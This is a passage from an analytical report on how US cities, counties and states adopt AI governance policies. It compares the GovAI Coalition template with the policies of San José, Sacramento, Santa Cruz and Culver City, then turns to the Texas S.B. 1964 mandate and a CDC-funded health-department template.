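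The template then assigns the chief information officer to direct technology and appoint a chief AI officer, who makes sure that the agency follows the policy. It also includes entries for a chief information security officer and a chief privacy officer. The agency's lawyers advise on risks, the purchasing office holds vendors to the policy, and the executive office may inspect and halt any department's use of AI. Every department must check its own compliance at least once a year.

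Four duties apply when the agency buys, builds or runs an AI system, besides upholding the principles:

- The chief AI officer coordinates an "AI Review" of the system's risks.
- The purchasing office gets a completed FactSheet from the vendor. For a system built in-house, the agency writes equivalent documentation.
- Contractors accept the coalition's contract terms or a similar addendum.
- If something goes wrong, the agency follows an incident response plan.

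The policy template contains very little about how to do an AI Review. The steps are in the separate manual and include risk analysis, an impact assessment, public engagement, preparation before launch and continuing monitoring. An agency that adopts the policy without the manual therefore promises a review it has not defined.

The list of prohibited uses gives six examples: covert real-time biometric identification, emotion analysis, fully automated decisions that substantially affect people and lack meaningful human oversight, social scoring, manipulation of people's behaviour, and autonomous weapons. In a margin note to the March 2024 edition, Leila Doty of San José's privacy team told agencies to replace these examples with their own list and recommended defining each entry.

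The template also requires an agency to stop using a system if the chief AI officer finds that it no longer has "positive utility" for residents, unless the city manager or council grants an exception. The agency can phase the system out if stopping at once would disrupt services. Employees who break the policy face discipline, up to dismissal, and contractors who break it may be in breach of contract. The 2025 edition adds two optional sections, one on exceptions and emergencies and one on redirecting staff who try to open a blocked AI tool to a page of approved alternatives.

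### What a signature can put into force

The last page of the template has signature lines for the chief information officer and the head of human resources or employee relations. The GovAI Coalition's guide describes a more formal route, in which staff ask the city council or county board to approve the policy. The adopters examined here seem to have used executive authority instead. San José's policy is part of its administrative manual, Santa Cruz's is an administrative procedure order, and Sacramento's has signature lines for the city manager and four other officers. This fits ICMA's 2024 survey, in which hardly any governing bodies had passed a resolution on AI.

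Some of the template takes full effect as soon as those officers sign. The definitions and principles need no further work, the public records clause restates duties that the agency already has, and the discipline clause relies on existing procedures. The prohibitions need almost no work either, though somebody should check whether any department already does anything they ban. The GovAI Coalition's starter guide, *How to start governing & using AI*, includes a draft email for asking the police and other departments about this.

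The other clauses need staff time for as long as the policy lasts. A city with 20 departments would have to do 20 compliance checks a year, and someone has to read the results. A vendor fills in the FactSheet at its own expense, but the city needs an employee who can tell a good answer from an evasive one. Lawyers and purchasing staff have to fit the contract terms to local rules. The retirement clause applies only when a system stops being useful, but the chief AI officer has to monitor every system the city runs to notice when that happens. A city without suitable staff would have to hire them, pay a consultant, or take the hours from other work.

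### San José as source and adopter

San José already had much of the template's content when the template came out in March 2024. The city's official copy of its own policy has an effective date of June 28, 2024, so the dates alone make San José look like an early adopter.

The review process shows the clearest overlap between San José's practices and the coalition's templates. San José's Digital Privacy Office was assessing algorithmic systems by October 2023, before the coalition first met. The City of San José later described a process with an initial risk analysis, an impact assessment for riskier proposals and continuing monitoring, all of which also appear in the coalition's manual. The City of San José's *AI Handbook* (2024), last updated five days after the templates came out, already refers employees to a city AI policy.

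The principles also suggest a link to San José. A planning association's entry for the City of San José's *AI Governance for San Jose* (2024), dated March 2024, lists all eight, starting with effectiveness. The city's policy uses the same order, but the template starts with human-centred design. While San José was still finishing its policy, Local News Matters reported that the city had created it in tandem with the coalition.

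The March 2024 edition also gives two jobs to a chief privacy officer who is missing from its list of roles. Staff must report harm to the "CPO", and the CPO decides when a system has outlived its use, but the list gives the privacy work to the chief AI officer. In San José, the digital privacy officer has a part in both jobs. The template probably descends from a San José draft in which somebody changed the officer's title in one place and missed it in two others. The 2025 edition corrects this by giving both jobs to the chief AI officer and adding an entry for the privacy officer.

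San José is therefore best treated as a co-author of the template, so its policy is poor evidence that the template spread. The 2024 edition credits more than 150 other agencies with the initial draft, but the catalogue entry for the *San Jose AI Policy Template* (2025) names only the city.

Sacramento is a clearer case of adoption, and its text shows which edition it came from. In the 2024 edition, the chief AI officer oversees the agency's digital privacy practices and "the privacy practices of AI systems". The 2025 edition moves the first duty to the privacy officer and drops the quoted phrase. Sacramento's policy gives both duties to its AI officer in nearly the 2024 wording, though it took effect on January 9, 2026, after the coalition had replaced that edition. The drafting may have taken a long time, or Sacramento may have copied another government that used the first edition. Either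 way, corrections to a template do not reach an agency that has already downloaded it.

The City of Santa Cruz's undated *Artificial Intelligence Appropriate Use Policy* begins with its own introduction, then copies most of the template's opening section almost word for word. Its sample citations name Google Bard and a 2023 version of ChatGPT, which suggests that the city combined the template with older guidance.

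### What three cities kept and changed

The table compares the three policies with the template. San José's column describes its 2024 policy, but the city approved an updated framework in April 2026, according to StateScoop's *San Jose, California, city leaders vote to make AI coalition an independent nonprofit*.

| Template clause | San José | Sacramento | Santa Cruz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight principles | Kept, reordered | Kept, equity reworded | Five kept in whole or part, in a list of twelve |
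| Chief AI officer | Cut; privacy officer does the work | Kept | Cut; IT manager does the work |
| AI Review | Kept | Kept, without a manual | Kept as a "risk review" |
| Vendor FactSheet | Softened to "on request" | Softened to "technical documentation" | Cut |
| Vendor contract terms | Softened to "on request" | Cut | Cut |
| Prohibited uses | Five of six kept, one narrowed | Replaced | Three kept, two softened |
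| Retirement of systems | Kept and expanded | Cut | Cut |
| Yearly check by departments | Cut | Cut | Kept |
| Discipline | Kept | Kept, shortened | Left to another city policy |
| Main additions | 24-hour deadline for reporting harm | Human review, notice to unions | List of approved tools, opt-out for the public |

All three cities weakened the clauses on vendors. This is surprising in San José, where trouble with vendors started the project. Under the city's policy, archived in AGORA as *San Jose AI Policy 1.7.12* (2024), vendors must disclose whether they use AI, but they must provide technical documentation only if the privacy officer requests it. The change may be sensible, because a large city buys a lot of software and requiring a full FactSheet for every minor product would slow purchasing. But it also gives vendors less reason to prepare a FactSheet in advance. Sacramento's policy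 requires staff to "obtain technical documentation" but does not specify what the documentation should contain.

The prohibited uses changed the most. San José dropped the ban on autonomous weapons and narrowed the ban on automated decisions to those that substantially affect people's "rights or safety". Under that wording, a fully automated decision about a small business grant might be allowed. Santa Cruz kept the bans on automated decisions, social scoring and manipulation, but made facial recognition and emotion recognition examples of systems that "might be deemed unauthorized", so an employee can't tell whether they are banned.

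Sacramento replaced all six examples with its own prohibitions, which include putting work data into unapproved public chatbots, using AI to answer job interview questions, and relying on AI alone to analyse the facts or law of a police investigation. The coalition had told agencies to write their own list, and Sacramento's covers things that city employees are much more likely to do than build an autonomous weapon, so the change is not simply a weakening. However, the new list does not specifically prohibit social scoring or covert facial recognition.

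Only San José kept the retirement clause, and it added requirements on who owns the data and whether the city can move it elsewhere. Sacramento and Santa Cruz also deleted the matching line from their lists of objectives, so they must have cut the clause on purpose. Perhaps neither wanted to promise to keep judging the value of every system.

Smaller edits show that the adopters thought about the text. The template lets the executive office inspect departments' use of AI "at its discretion", while Santa Cruz's policy calls for regular inspections by an IT manager. The Santa Cruz policy also recommends telling people when they are dealing with an AI tool and giving them a way to opt out. Sacramento added a clause, under the state law on public-sector bargaining, that commits the city to try to notify unions before it introduces AI that could have more than a trivial effect on working conditions.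 Neither the template nor San José's 2024 policy has anything similar. In March 2026, San José's largest public-sector union proposed contract terms that would bar the city from replacing workers with AI.

### Two definitions of an AI system

The template gives two inconsistent definitions of "AI system". The opening section defines it as any data system, software, hardware or tool "that operates in whole or in part using AI". The list of terms at the end defines it, without mentioning AI, as any system, software, sensor or process that "automatically generates outputs", such as predictions or recommendations, that support or replace human decisions.

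A spreadsheet that ranks grant applications with a fixed formula contains no AI, so the first definition excludes it, but the second includes it because it automatically produces recommendations. A word processor with an AI grammar checker runs partly on AI, so the first definition includes it, but it arguably falls outside the second because its suggestions have little to do with decisions. The duty to conduct a review applies to "AI systems", so an agency that kept both definitions could not be sure whether it had to review either tool.

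Both editions of the template contain the two definitions, so the coalition did not resolve the conflict when it revised the text. The first edition credits the opening definition to a federal executive order, and the second edition keeps the wording but drops the credit. Santa Cruz kept only the first definition, and Sacramento kept only the second, unchanged. San José also kept only the second but added a requirement that the system "uses AI", which excludes the spreadsheet.

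The drafters in each city may have noticed the conflict, or they may have removed a duplicate while putting their definitions in one place. As a result, the three cities' policies share many sentences but differ in breadth. Read literally, Santa Cruz's policy covers any office software with an AI feature. Sacramento's definition covers ordinary automation, although its scope clause refers to systems "with AI capabilities", which probably narrows the policy's reach. A similarity score would not reveal these differences, because each city's definition closely matches a passage in the template.

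### Members and adopters

An agency joins the GovAI Coalition by filling in a registration form. The *Join the Coalition* page lists what it describes as over 600 public members, including Tempe and Seattle, which had AI rules before the coalition existed. Sacramento County is also listed, but this does not show that the county has used the template, and the neighbouring city's policy is not evidence either way.

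The list has more entries than governments. Hennepin County, Corpus Christi and several others appear twice. Los Angeles County is listed along with its fire, public works, internal services, sheriff's and children's departments. Some entries, such as Santa Clara University, are not governments. The private total of 850 or 900 agencies may be more accurate, but both it and the list measure interest in the coalition rather than use of its templates.

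In March 2024, the coalition aimed for 100 public agencies to have "adopted policies or practices based on the templates" within a year. In November 2024, Gehami told SPUR that more than 100 agencies "have adopted or are in the process of adopting" the coalition's materials. That count combines agencies that had finished with agencies that had only started. The materials also include information about what to expect of vendors, so an agency could count without having any AI use policy. The number of agencies that had finished adopting such a policy could be much lower than 100.

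The GovAI Coalition's August 2025 slides are even less precise. The first achievement they list for the coalition's more than 2,500 members is creating AI policies for their agencies based on the templates. The members are individuals from 850 agencies, and several can work for the same agency. The claim presumably means that some members have created policies, but the slides don't include a count.

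Text comparison confirms two adopters besides San José, namely Sacramento and Santa Cruz. The real total is almost certainly higher and could plausibly be in the dozens given the size of the network, but the coalition's statements do not establish it. A researcher should be able to get a better count from the shared repository where the coalition asks agencies to upload their finished policies, by counting those with an effective date and comparing their text with both editions of the template.

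### Saved effort, bargaining power and small towns

The coalition makes two arguments for sharing templates. The first is that sharing saves effort. Volunteers spent hundreds of hours on the original documents, outside their normal jobs, and hundreds of governments would waste time by repeating that work. The argument is convincing for drafting. Sacramento and Santa Cruz both edited the text heavily, but they started with workable definitions and a list of issues to consider.

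The second argument is that agencies can bargain better together. Gehami told SPUR that no single agency is big enough to influence how companies develop AI, but that agencies with common expectations have leverage. If enough governments demand the same FactSheet, a vendor that refuses to fill it in will lose sales. Companies also benefit, since they can prepare one set of answers for hundreds of customers.

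The coalition aimed to have 200 FactSheets in its vendor registry by March 2025, but five months after that deadline its slides showed just over 50. The shortfall was not a general failure to deliver, since the coalition collected more than 50 shared examples of AI use against a target of 45. Vendors have little reason to complete a form that few customers insist on. Joint bargaining depends on many governments making the same demand, yet all three cities softened or removed it when they edited the template. The freedom to edit makes the policy easier to adopt, but it weakens the bargaining argument for a common text.

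The main objection to the template is that large governments wrote it around officers that small governments do not have. The chairs of the first working groups came from San Antonio, San Diego, Austin, Long Beach, Cleveland and St. Paul, along with San Diego County, Portland's transit agency and Colorado's revenue department. The coalition still presents its templates as useful to "even the smallest towns", and its members include Nederland, Colorado, which has about 1,500 residents. A town that size is unlikely to have a chief information security officer, let alone a chief AI officer.

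The coalition's starter guide reduces the officers to five roles, covering cybersecurity, law, purchasing, technology and AI. According to the August 2025 slides, existing staff should fill these roles, and one person can hold several. The AI expert does not need to be an expert yet and can learn through the coalition. Its *Committees & Working Groups* page also offers agencies one-to-one support.

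Combining roles helps more with missing job titles than with a shortage of staff time. A town clerk who becomes the AI expert still has the rest of a clerk's job to do, and the starter guide also calls for the expert to convene a standing group that meets regularly. Combining roles also removes some of the checks in the template, where one officer reviews a system, another buys it and the executive office can inspect both. Santa Cruz, which is much smaller than San José, gave most of these duties to its IT department. The department approves tools, reviews their risks and inspects their use, so an IT manager may end up inspecting a system that the same department approved.

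A small town could reasonably adopt the definitions, the data rules and a short list of bans, name one person to approve tools, and leave out the rest until it has the staff. But the template gives little guidance on what a town can skip. The 2025 edition marks only the sections on exceptions and blocked platforms as optional, not the AI Review or the yearly check by every department.

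## Wording taken from executive orders or required by law

The GovAI template's broader definition of an AI system, the one that covers a word processor with an AI grammar checker, comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined an AI system as any software, hardware, data system or similar tool "that operates in whole or in part using AI".

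Biden's executive order gave instructions to federal agencies and had no authority over cities. A handbook for Michigan municipalities from the University of Michigan's Science, Technology, and Public Policy Program (2024) called the order and a related draft memorandum the most detailed look so far at what AI governance might become, but found little in them for small municipalities. Local governments still used the order. Four days after Biden signed it, the City of Seattle (2023) released a generative AI policy and announced that it "aligns with" the order. Seattle is very unlikely to have based its policy on a four-day-old text, and it already had rules for AI in October, so the announcement is better read as a claim to legitimacy than as a sign of borrowing.

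### How the order's definition spread

The borrowed definition came with the GovAI template. The first edition, from March 2024, repeated the definition in President Biden's executive order and credited the order in a footnote. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025, and three days later signed Executive Order 14179, which called for agencies to revoke guidance issued under Biden's order, according to Covington's *The White House Sets Forth Vision for AI Procurement and Deployment* (2025). The template's 2025 edition kept the definition but dropped the footnote, presumably because Biden's order was no longer in force.

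Cities and counties have kept adopting those words. The City of Santa Cruz uses them to define an "AI system or technologies". In Alabama, Jefferson County's *Acceptable Artificial Intelligence Usage Rule* (2025), dated three months after the revocation, uses them to define its scope. Neither mentions the order. Jefferson County's rule has little else in common with the GovAI template, so the wording probably didn't come from there.

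Jefferson County also shows that the reach of the order's definition depends on what "AI" means, because the order defined an AI system as anything that uses AI. The county describes AI as an attempt to reproduce "core cognitive functions" such as learning and reasoning, while the template uses a definition from Congress based on what a system produces. A simple forecasting tool might fall under the template but not the county's rule, even though both documents define their scope in the same words.

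The most complete copy is in the City of Culver City's *Culver City and Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a California policy that took effect on March 13, 2026, almost fourteen months after the order was revoked. It has the order's definition near the top and the template's other, conflicting definition at the end. Its acknowledgement credits "over 150 state and local agencies", the wording of the template's first edition. Culver City is therefore a third confirmed adopter of the template besides San José. Like Sacramento, it used an edition that the coalition had already replaced.

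Culver City also copied notes that the template's editors had written for drafters. The first edition's margin comments contained sample definitions of prohibited uses, each labelled "Example definition". The city pasted these definitions into its policy with the label, so an employee can't be sure whether they are binding. When the city added its own ban on deepfakes, it labelled that definition an example too.

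Culver City did give the text some thought, though. It added a clause protecting employees from discipline for an AI system's mistakes if they used the system in good faith and followed the rules. Its AI Review must consider the effect on employees. The city also kept the requirements for a vendor fact sheet and contract terms, which San José, Sacramento and Santa Cruz had softened or cut.

### What the revocation changes

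The revocation has almost no legal effect on local policies that copied the definition. A city policy is in force because the manager or council approved it, so its wording means the same thing whatever happens to the source document. This is true even if a footnote credits the order, because the footnote only shows where the drafter found the text.

Revoking the order could cause problems for a policy that cites it instead of including its own definition. American courts generally read a reference to a specific law as adopting the law's text as it stood when the reference was made, so the definition would probably still apply. But employees would have to look up a revoked order to find out what their own rules cover, and a city attorney might have to explain why it still matters.

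In California, Alameda County's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Policy* (2024) mentions Biden's order but does not use its definition. The order appears in a paragraph about laws the county is watching, alongside Governor Gavin Newsom's order of September 2023. The mention creates no duties, so the revocation changes nothing that staff must do, but it leaves the policy's account of federal law outdated. The county promised to update the policy periodically, though the document's history lists only the original version.

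Linking to a web page that can change is riskier than citing a revoked order. The County of Monterey has adopted the information security and privacy definitions in an online glossary kept by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The glossary defines *artificial intelligence system* in the same words as Biden's order, but credits the definition to a NIST publication on secure software. If the county's clause covers that entry, the order's definition applies in Monterey even though no one there chose it. NIST could also rewrite the entry, which would leave it unclear whether the county's rule had changed too.

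### The definition of AI in federal law

The definition of "artificial intelligence" itself has a more secure source, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and is now section 9401(3) of title 15 of the U.S. Code (2024). According to *Lineage Entries*, a collection of expert notes on legal definitions of AI by Custis, Walker and colleagues, Congress took most of the wording from a 2019 recommendation of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Congress then added a description of how AI systems perceive their surroundings, build models and infer options.

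Trump's order of January 2025 also uses this definition (Federal Register, 2025). His administration revoked Biden's order but kept the definition of AI that order relied on. Six executive orders issued by the two presidents between 2023 and 2025 include it, according to Walker's entry on the act. A template that cites the statute is much less likely to need correcting after an election.

The policies of San José, the City of Sacramento, Santa Cruz, Culver City and the County of Monterey contain all or part of the same wording, and any of these governments could have taken it directly from the statute. Sacramento County's *6-3003* has an edited version that omits the phrase about human-defined objectives and adds "summarizations" to the things an AI system can make. The county's sentence and the matching template sentence have a Jaccard similarity of 14/21, or 0.67, so a search with a strict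 threshold would miss the connection.

Sacramento County's scope clause is better evidence of copying. It covers people who may be "purchasing, configuring, developing, operating, maintaining, or decommissioning" AI systems or "leveraging AI systems to provide services" to the county. Apart from "decommissioning", this is the template's list in the same order, and the statute has nothing like it. The clause makes it very likely that the county used the template or a text derived from it, which could not be concluded from the county's place on the GovAI Coalition's membership list.

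The county's edits address two weaknesses that Walker finds in the statute, though the county may not have intended this. The statute predates ChatGPT and does not mention generating content, although Walker thinks it can still be read to include generative AI. It is also written for systems whose objectives people set, so it fits poorly with AI agents that choose some of their own. The OECD revised its definition to deal with both problems, and Texas closely paraphrased the revision in the law discussed below.

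| Text | Objectives | Outputs named | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Human-defined | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Real or virtual |
| Federal statute | Human-defined | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Real or virtual |
| Sacramento County | Not mentioned | Same, plus summarizations | Real or virtual |
| OECD, revised | Explicit or implicit | Same as 2019, plus content | Physical or virtual |
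| Texas, 2025 | Explicit or implicit | Same as 2019, plus content | Physical or virtual |

A Texas city that adopts the GovAI template will therefore have one definition in its policy and another in state law. The difference rarely matters because most tools meet both definitions, but the city has to follow the state's definition when a tool meets only one.

The federal government's definitions of AI are also inconsistent. Walker criticises memorandum M-25-21, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) guidance to agencies on using AI, for relying on an older definition from a 2018 defence act. A city that borrowed from the memorandum would have a third version. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), Aspen Digital's handbook for people who write or interpret AI laws, treats each definition as a choice that affects a law's scope and enforcement, and rejects the idea that only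 one is correct. A city that copies a definition also makes this choice, perhaps without realising it.

### A voluntary framework and a shared reading list

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is a voluntary guide that divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation can follow it closely without copying any of its sentences, so text comparison will miss most of its influence. The GovAI policy template does not mention the framework.

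Associations have recommended NIST's framework alongside other federal texts. In its *Generative AI Resolution* (2024), the National League of Cities mentions the framework and the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and asks Congress for a regulatory framework that still protects local decision making. The National Governors Association's *State Resource List on AI* (2024) links to Biden's order, a draft OMB memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI, the Blueprint and NIST's framework. One link goes to an August 2022 draft of the framework, although NIST had published the final version a year before the list came out.

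This reading list makes it harder to trace wording between governors' executive orders on generative AI. If two orders from 2024 both promise "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, the governors' staff may have read the same federal document, such as Biden's order, which has the phrase in its title, without seeing each other's orders. Newsom's order cannot have borrowed from Biden's because it came out almost two months earlier. As with city policies, the best evidence of copying between governors would be a long match found in none of the federal texts on the list, such as an identical set of deadlines or the same unusual duty for the same kind of office.

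### What 21 local policies borrowed

In 2025 the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an advocacy group, analysed public AI policies and guidance from 21 cities and counties. CDT's summary, reproduced as the Benton Institute's *AI in Local Government*, lists five trends, the first of which is that the policies draw on federal, state and other local guidance. Maddy Dwyer, who co-wrote the review, went further in Route Fifty's *How local governments are keeping AI under control* (2025), saying that localities had largely developed their policies by borrowing language and content from other governments and organisations. Dwyer named the GovAI templates as one useful source.

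This supports the view that borrowing is normal, but it does not show how much text the policies share. "Drawing from" guidance could mean copying a page, adopting a principle or citing a document in a footnote. Route Fifty reports that 14 of the 21 policies make staff ultimately responsible for appropriate use and at least a dozen address disclosure, but it gives no figures for borrowing. The review covered only published policies, so it can't show whether unpublished ones borrow more or less.

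The other trends could easily arise without copying. The three most common concerns were bias, unreliable output, and privacy and security, which are the obvious problems with chatbots. The policies also stress compliance with existing laws on public records and data, and governments in the same state have the same laws.

In Route Fifty's *How local governments can prioritize responsible AI adoption* (2025), an interviewee cites CDT as finding that only 21 of roughly 22,000 cities and counties have public AI use policies. This is almost certainly too low as a national count, and the 21 are better treated as a sample. In ICMA's spring 2024 survey, about 57 of the 635 governments that responded had an organisation-wide policy or strategy, although some of those may not have been public.

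### Texas orders its governments to adopt a code

The borrowing described so far was voluntary. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964*, which took effect on September 1, 2025, made adoption compulsory for state agencies and local governments that use AI. The bill passed the House 104 to 6, and the Senate passed the final version with one vote against.

The act required the Department of Information Resources (DIR), the state's technology agency, to write a code of ethics for AI. The code had to align with version 1.0 of NIST's framework and cover human oversight, fairness and accuracy, transparency, privacy and security, redress, and regular evaluation. DIR also had to write minimum standards for "heightened scrutiny" systems, meaning systems intended to make a consequential decision on their own or to be a "controlling factor" in one. A consequential decision is one that significantly affects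 a person's access to a government service. State agencies and local governments "shall adopt" both the code and the standards.

A voluntary guide from NIST, a federal agency, now shapes binding rules in Texas. The state's act names version 1.0 of the guide, so the reference could become outdated if NIST replaces that version.

Critics of Workday's model bill saw the phrase "controlling factor" as a loophole. The Texas act uses the same phrase but closes much of the loophole by counting a factor as controlling if it is the main basis for a decision or could change the outcome. A city could not avoid the standards just by having an employee sign off on a ranking that decides who gets housing aid. However, the act exempts systems that perform "a preparatory task", and a city might argue that ranking applicants is only preparation.

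The duties are much lighter for local governments than for state agencies:

| Duty in the act | State agencies | Local governments |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the code and minimum standards | Yes | Yes |
| Post a standard notice about public-facing or decision-making AI | Yes | Yes |
| Review heightened scrutiny systems | Yes, within a wider inventory | Yes, sent to DIR only on request |
| Inventory all AI systems | Yes | No |
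| Confirm compliance to the state | Yes | No |
| Report known violations to the attorney general | Yes | No |

The act sets no deadline for local governments to adopt the code and no fine for those that don't. The attorney general can ask a court to stop a violation and must run a web page for complaints from the public. The most detailed penalties are for vendors, which can lose state contracts if they do not correct a violation after two notices.

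### The code since its adoption

The Texas Department of Information Resources (DIR) published a proposed AI code of ethics on November 7, 2025. Government Technology's *DIR Proposes Statewide AI Code of Ethics for Government Use* lists its seven principles: human oversight, fairness, accuracy, redress, transparency, privacy and security. DIR's board adopted the final rules in February 2026 as part of chapter 219 of the Texas Administrative Code. The University of Texas at El Paso's summary, *TAC219 General Information*, has the same seven headings plus accountability and evaluation.

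Some of the duties are specific. People must be able to review what a system does and switch it off if it causes harm. A government must name a contact for anyone who wants to challenge a harmful AI decision and set up an internal procedure for reviewing such challenges. It may not present an AI system as a human, and it must keep records of each system's data sources, performance and changes. These duties require more than a statement of principles, and each should leave evidence that an outsider could ask for.

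The university's summary, by contrast, could have come from almost any public body in Texas. It restates the code under its headings and adds an email address for questions. The web page alone can't show whether the university has carried out its duties, since its procedures may be elsewhere.

School districts must follow the rules too. EdTX's *Texas K-12 AI Compliance Guide* (2026) turns them into a one-page checklist. A district must appoint an AI risk officer, who certifies risk assessments and approves the deployment of heightened scrutiny systems, and the superintendent must receive notice of each approval. The checklist also includes duties from other laws, such as getting parents' written consent before collecting students' faceprints or voiceprints.

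Summaries can change the scope of a rule, just as edits to a template can. The EdTX checklist first defines heightened scrutiny AI as systems "making or influencing" consequential decisions, but later describes them as systems that control or automate a decision without meaningful human review. If software recommends a class placement and a teacher confirms it after reading the student's file, the first description covers the software but the second seems to exclude it. Under the act, coverage may depend on whether the recommendation could have changed the placement. A district that relies only on the second description might skip an assessment that the law requires.

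By May 2026, DIR had begun to put the rules into practice, as Government Technology's *DIR Advances Statewide Artificial Intelligence Governance Work* reports. It had published the standard notice, a form called AI System Facts, and a free training course. It had also received 87 applications from training programmes for state certification under a separate 2025 law. It certified 57 and rejected 21 for not meeting the standard.

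DIR is less strict about the notices that tell residents about a government's AI. It checks the content of training courses, but governments do not have to send their notices back for review. A city could post a vague notice, or none, and DIR might not find out unless somebody complained.

State agencies face closer checks. DIR expected them to adopt AI ethics policies by August 2026. It also added questions to a regular survey of agencies' technology, asking which applications use AI, which need heightened scrutiny and how the agency reduces the risks. Every agency responded. The answers are self-reported, but naming specific systems takes more work than copying a policy.

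DIR has also offered its own acceptable use policy to state and local governments, and expects other agencies to use it as a template. Texas policies will probably become more alike, partly because the law requires the same code and partly because the state supplies optional text to go with it. A similarity score could not distinguish required wording from wording adopted for convenience, so a researcher would have to set aside the required wording first, as with passages from a statute.

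### Deadlines in Ohio and Washington

Ohio's 2025 budget law, House Bill 96, required the state education department to write a model AI policy by the end of 2025 and required public school districts to adopt a policy by July 1, 2026. A district could adopt the state's model or write its own. Adopting the model is the easiest way to comply, especially for a small district with a few months to act. The number of districts that adopted the model unchanged would be a good measure of how the deadline affected drafting, but not of what teachers and students did afterward.

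OMB's memorandum M-24-10, from March 2024, gave each federal agency 180 days to publish either a plan for complying with it or a statement that the agency did not use the kinds of AI it covered. M-25-21 replaced it in April 2025 and again required plans within 180 days. In both memoranda, OMB promised agencies a template for the plans, so matching headings show only that agencies followed instructions. It is more useful to compare what each agency wrote under those headings, such as which office can stop an unsafe system and how the agency grants waivers.

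Some cities may have adopted wording from these memoranda, which do not bind them. M-24-10 gave special attention to AI that affects people's rights or safety. Three months later, San José's policy limited the template's ban on fully automated decisions to those affecting "the rights or safety of individuals". The timing is consistent with borrowing, but the phrase is common enough that the city could have chosen it independently.

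### Whether mandates are worth having

The best argument for a mandate is that many small governments, like most of those in the Pennsylvania survey, would otherwise have no rules. Under the Texas code, a resident of a small town should have someone to contact about a harmful AI decision, even if the town would never have thought to appoint one.

A mandate can also strengthen governments' position with vendors. The GovAI Coalition hoped its members would all demand the same information from vendors, but most of the adopters examined earlier softened that demand. A Texas city has less freedom to do so. According to EdTX, contracts must require vendors of heightened scrutiny systems to use a risk management framework such as NIST's. A vendor that refuses would have trouble selling those systems anywhere in the state's public sector.

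Legal clarity is a weaker argument. A single state definition settles in principle which systems the law covers, but the exemption for preparatory tasks and the differing descriptions in the EdTX checklist leave plenty of room for dispute. A small government may need a lawyer to decide whether its software requires heightened scrutiny.

The main argument against mandates is that adopting a document is much easier than doing what it requires. A council can adopt the Texas code in one vote, but naming a risk officer, assessing systems and answering complaints take staff time every year. The act offers local governments advice and training materials but no money for staff. If the state counts only adoptions, a busy town has a strong incentive to hold the vote and do nothing more. Meyer and Rowan would expect decoupling here, because the town needs to look compliant and nobody inspects its work.

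The Texas act reduces this problem by tying many of its duties to the systems a government uses. Duties that grow with the risk are easier for a small government to take seriously. A town whose staff use a chatbot only to draft letters must adopt the code and train people, but it has no heightened scrutiny systems to assess. The GovAI template, by contrast, calls for a review of AI systems generally, whatever the size of the agency.

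A mandate like this seems better than leaving small governments without rules, if the state asks for more than proof of adoption. In Texas, DIR can already request any local government's review of its heightened scrutiny systems. It could request reviews from a random sample of cities, counties and school districts each year to find any that had only passed a resolution.

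## The grant-funded template for health departments

The federal government has paid for an AI policy template for health departments. Its use is optional, unlike the code that Texas requires its local governments to adopt. The Kansas Health Institute, a nonprofit policy research organisation in Topeka, released the template in January 2025 with the nonprofit Health Resources in Action and Wichita State University's Community Engagement Institute. Lin, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Developing Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policies for Public Health Organizations*, present it as a resource for organisations writing or revising an AI policy.

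### Who paid for the template

The money came from the Public Health Infrastructure Grant, a five-year programme that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) started in late 2022. Most of the grant goes directly to state, local and territorial health departments for staff, data systems and other basic needs. A smaller part pays national organisations to help those departments, partly through regional hubs that offer training and advice. The Kansas Health Institute belongs to the hub for Region 7, which covers Kansas, Missouri, Iowa and Nebraska. The institute's share probably came through the National Network of Public Health Institutes, one of the grant's national partners. Two of the network's analysts also reviewed the template.

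In a June 2026 interview with the Association of State and Territorial Health Officials (ASTHO, 2026), Tatiana Lin, the template's lead author, said the grant allowed the institute to start the work and later paid for training and direct help to health departments. The template's funding statement names the grant without giving its amount, and includes a disclaimer that the contents are not necessarily the CDC's official views.

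The grant seems to pay only for help. Neither the funding statements nor the CDC's advice makes an AI policy a condition of receiving money, and the CDC designed the grant before ChatGPT came out. The pressure on departments is therefore normative rather than coercive, though a department that depends on CDC money may take a suggestion from the CDC more seriously than the same suggestion from a stranger.

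### Sample clauses and the advice beside them

The template opens with purpose, scope and core principles, then covers data privacy, bias mitigation, human oversight, transparency, community engagement, and training. Shorter sections deal with copyright, environmental impact, buying AI tools and evaluation. It is mainly about publicly accessible AI systems, especially generative ones, so it is narrower in scope than the GovAI Coalition's template for cities.

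In *Developing AI Policies for Public Health Organizations*, the launch slides by Lin, Rowell and colleagues (2025) show how the sections on bias and human oversight work. Each section explains why the topic matters, tells a hypothetical story, summarises the usual provisions and offers sample clauses that start with "[Organization]". In the story about human oversight, staff use AI to compare states' medical marijuana laws and the tool misses important legal differences. The suggested remedies are training, state-specific prompts and expert review. The sample clauses ban fully automated decisions, match oversight to the risk of the task, and protect employees who report misuse of AI.

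The slides contain eight sample clauses on these two topics, but only two would change anything on the day of adoption. One requires users to fact-check AI output, and the other bans fully automated decisions. The remaining six say what the organisation "will" do. Four of those promise further documents or procedures: guidance on writing prompts, guidelines on recording AI use, a process for oversight and a process for investigating errors. None of the eight has a deadline, so if a department fills in only its name, an inspector could never call the promised work late.

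The template leaves the hardest choices to the department, which has to decide which tasks are high risk, who investigates errors and what the training covers. The clause on oversight sends riskier tasks through "the established quality assurance process", which assumes the department has one. Lin and colleagues left these choices open on purpose. Before drafting, a department is supposed to name the problems it wants to solve and ask whether AI would help, plan how to manage the change among staff, and check each sample clause against its own mission and resources.

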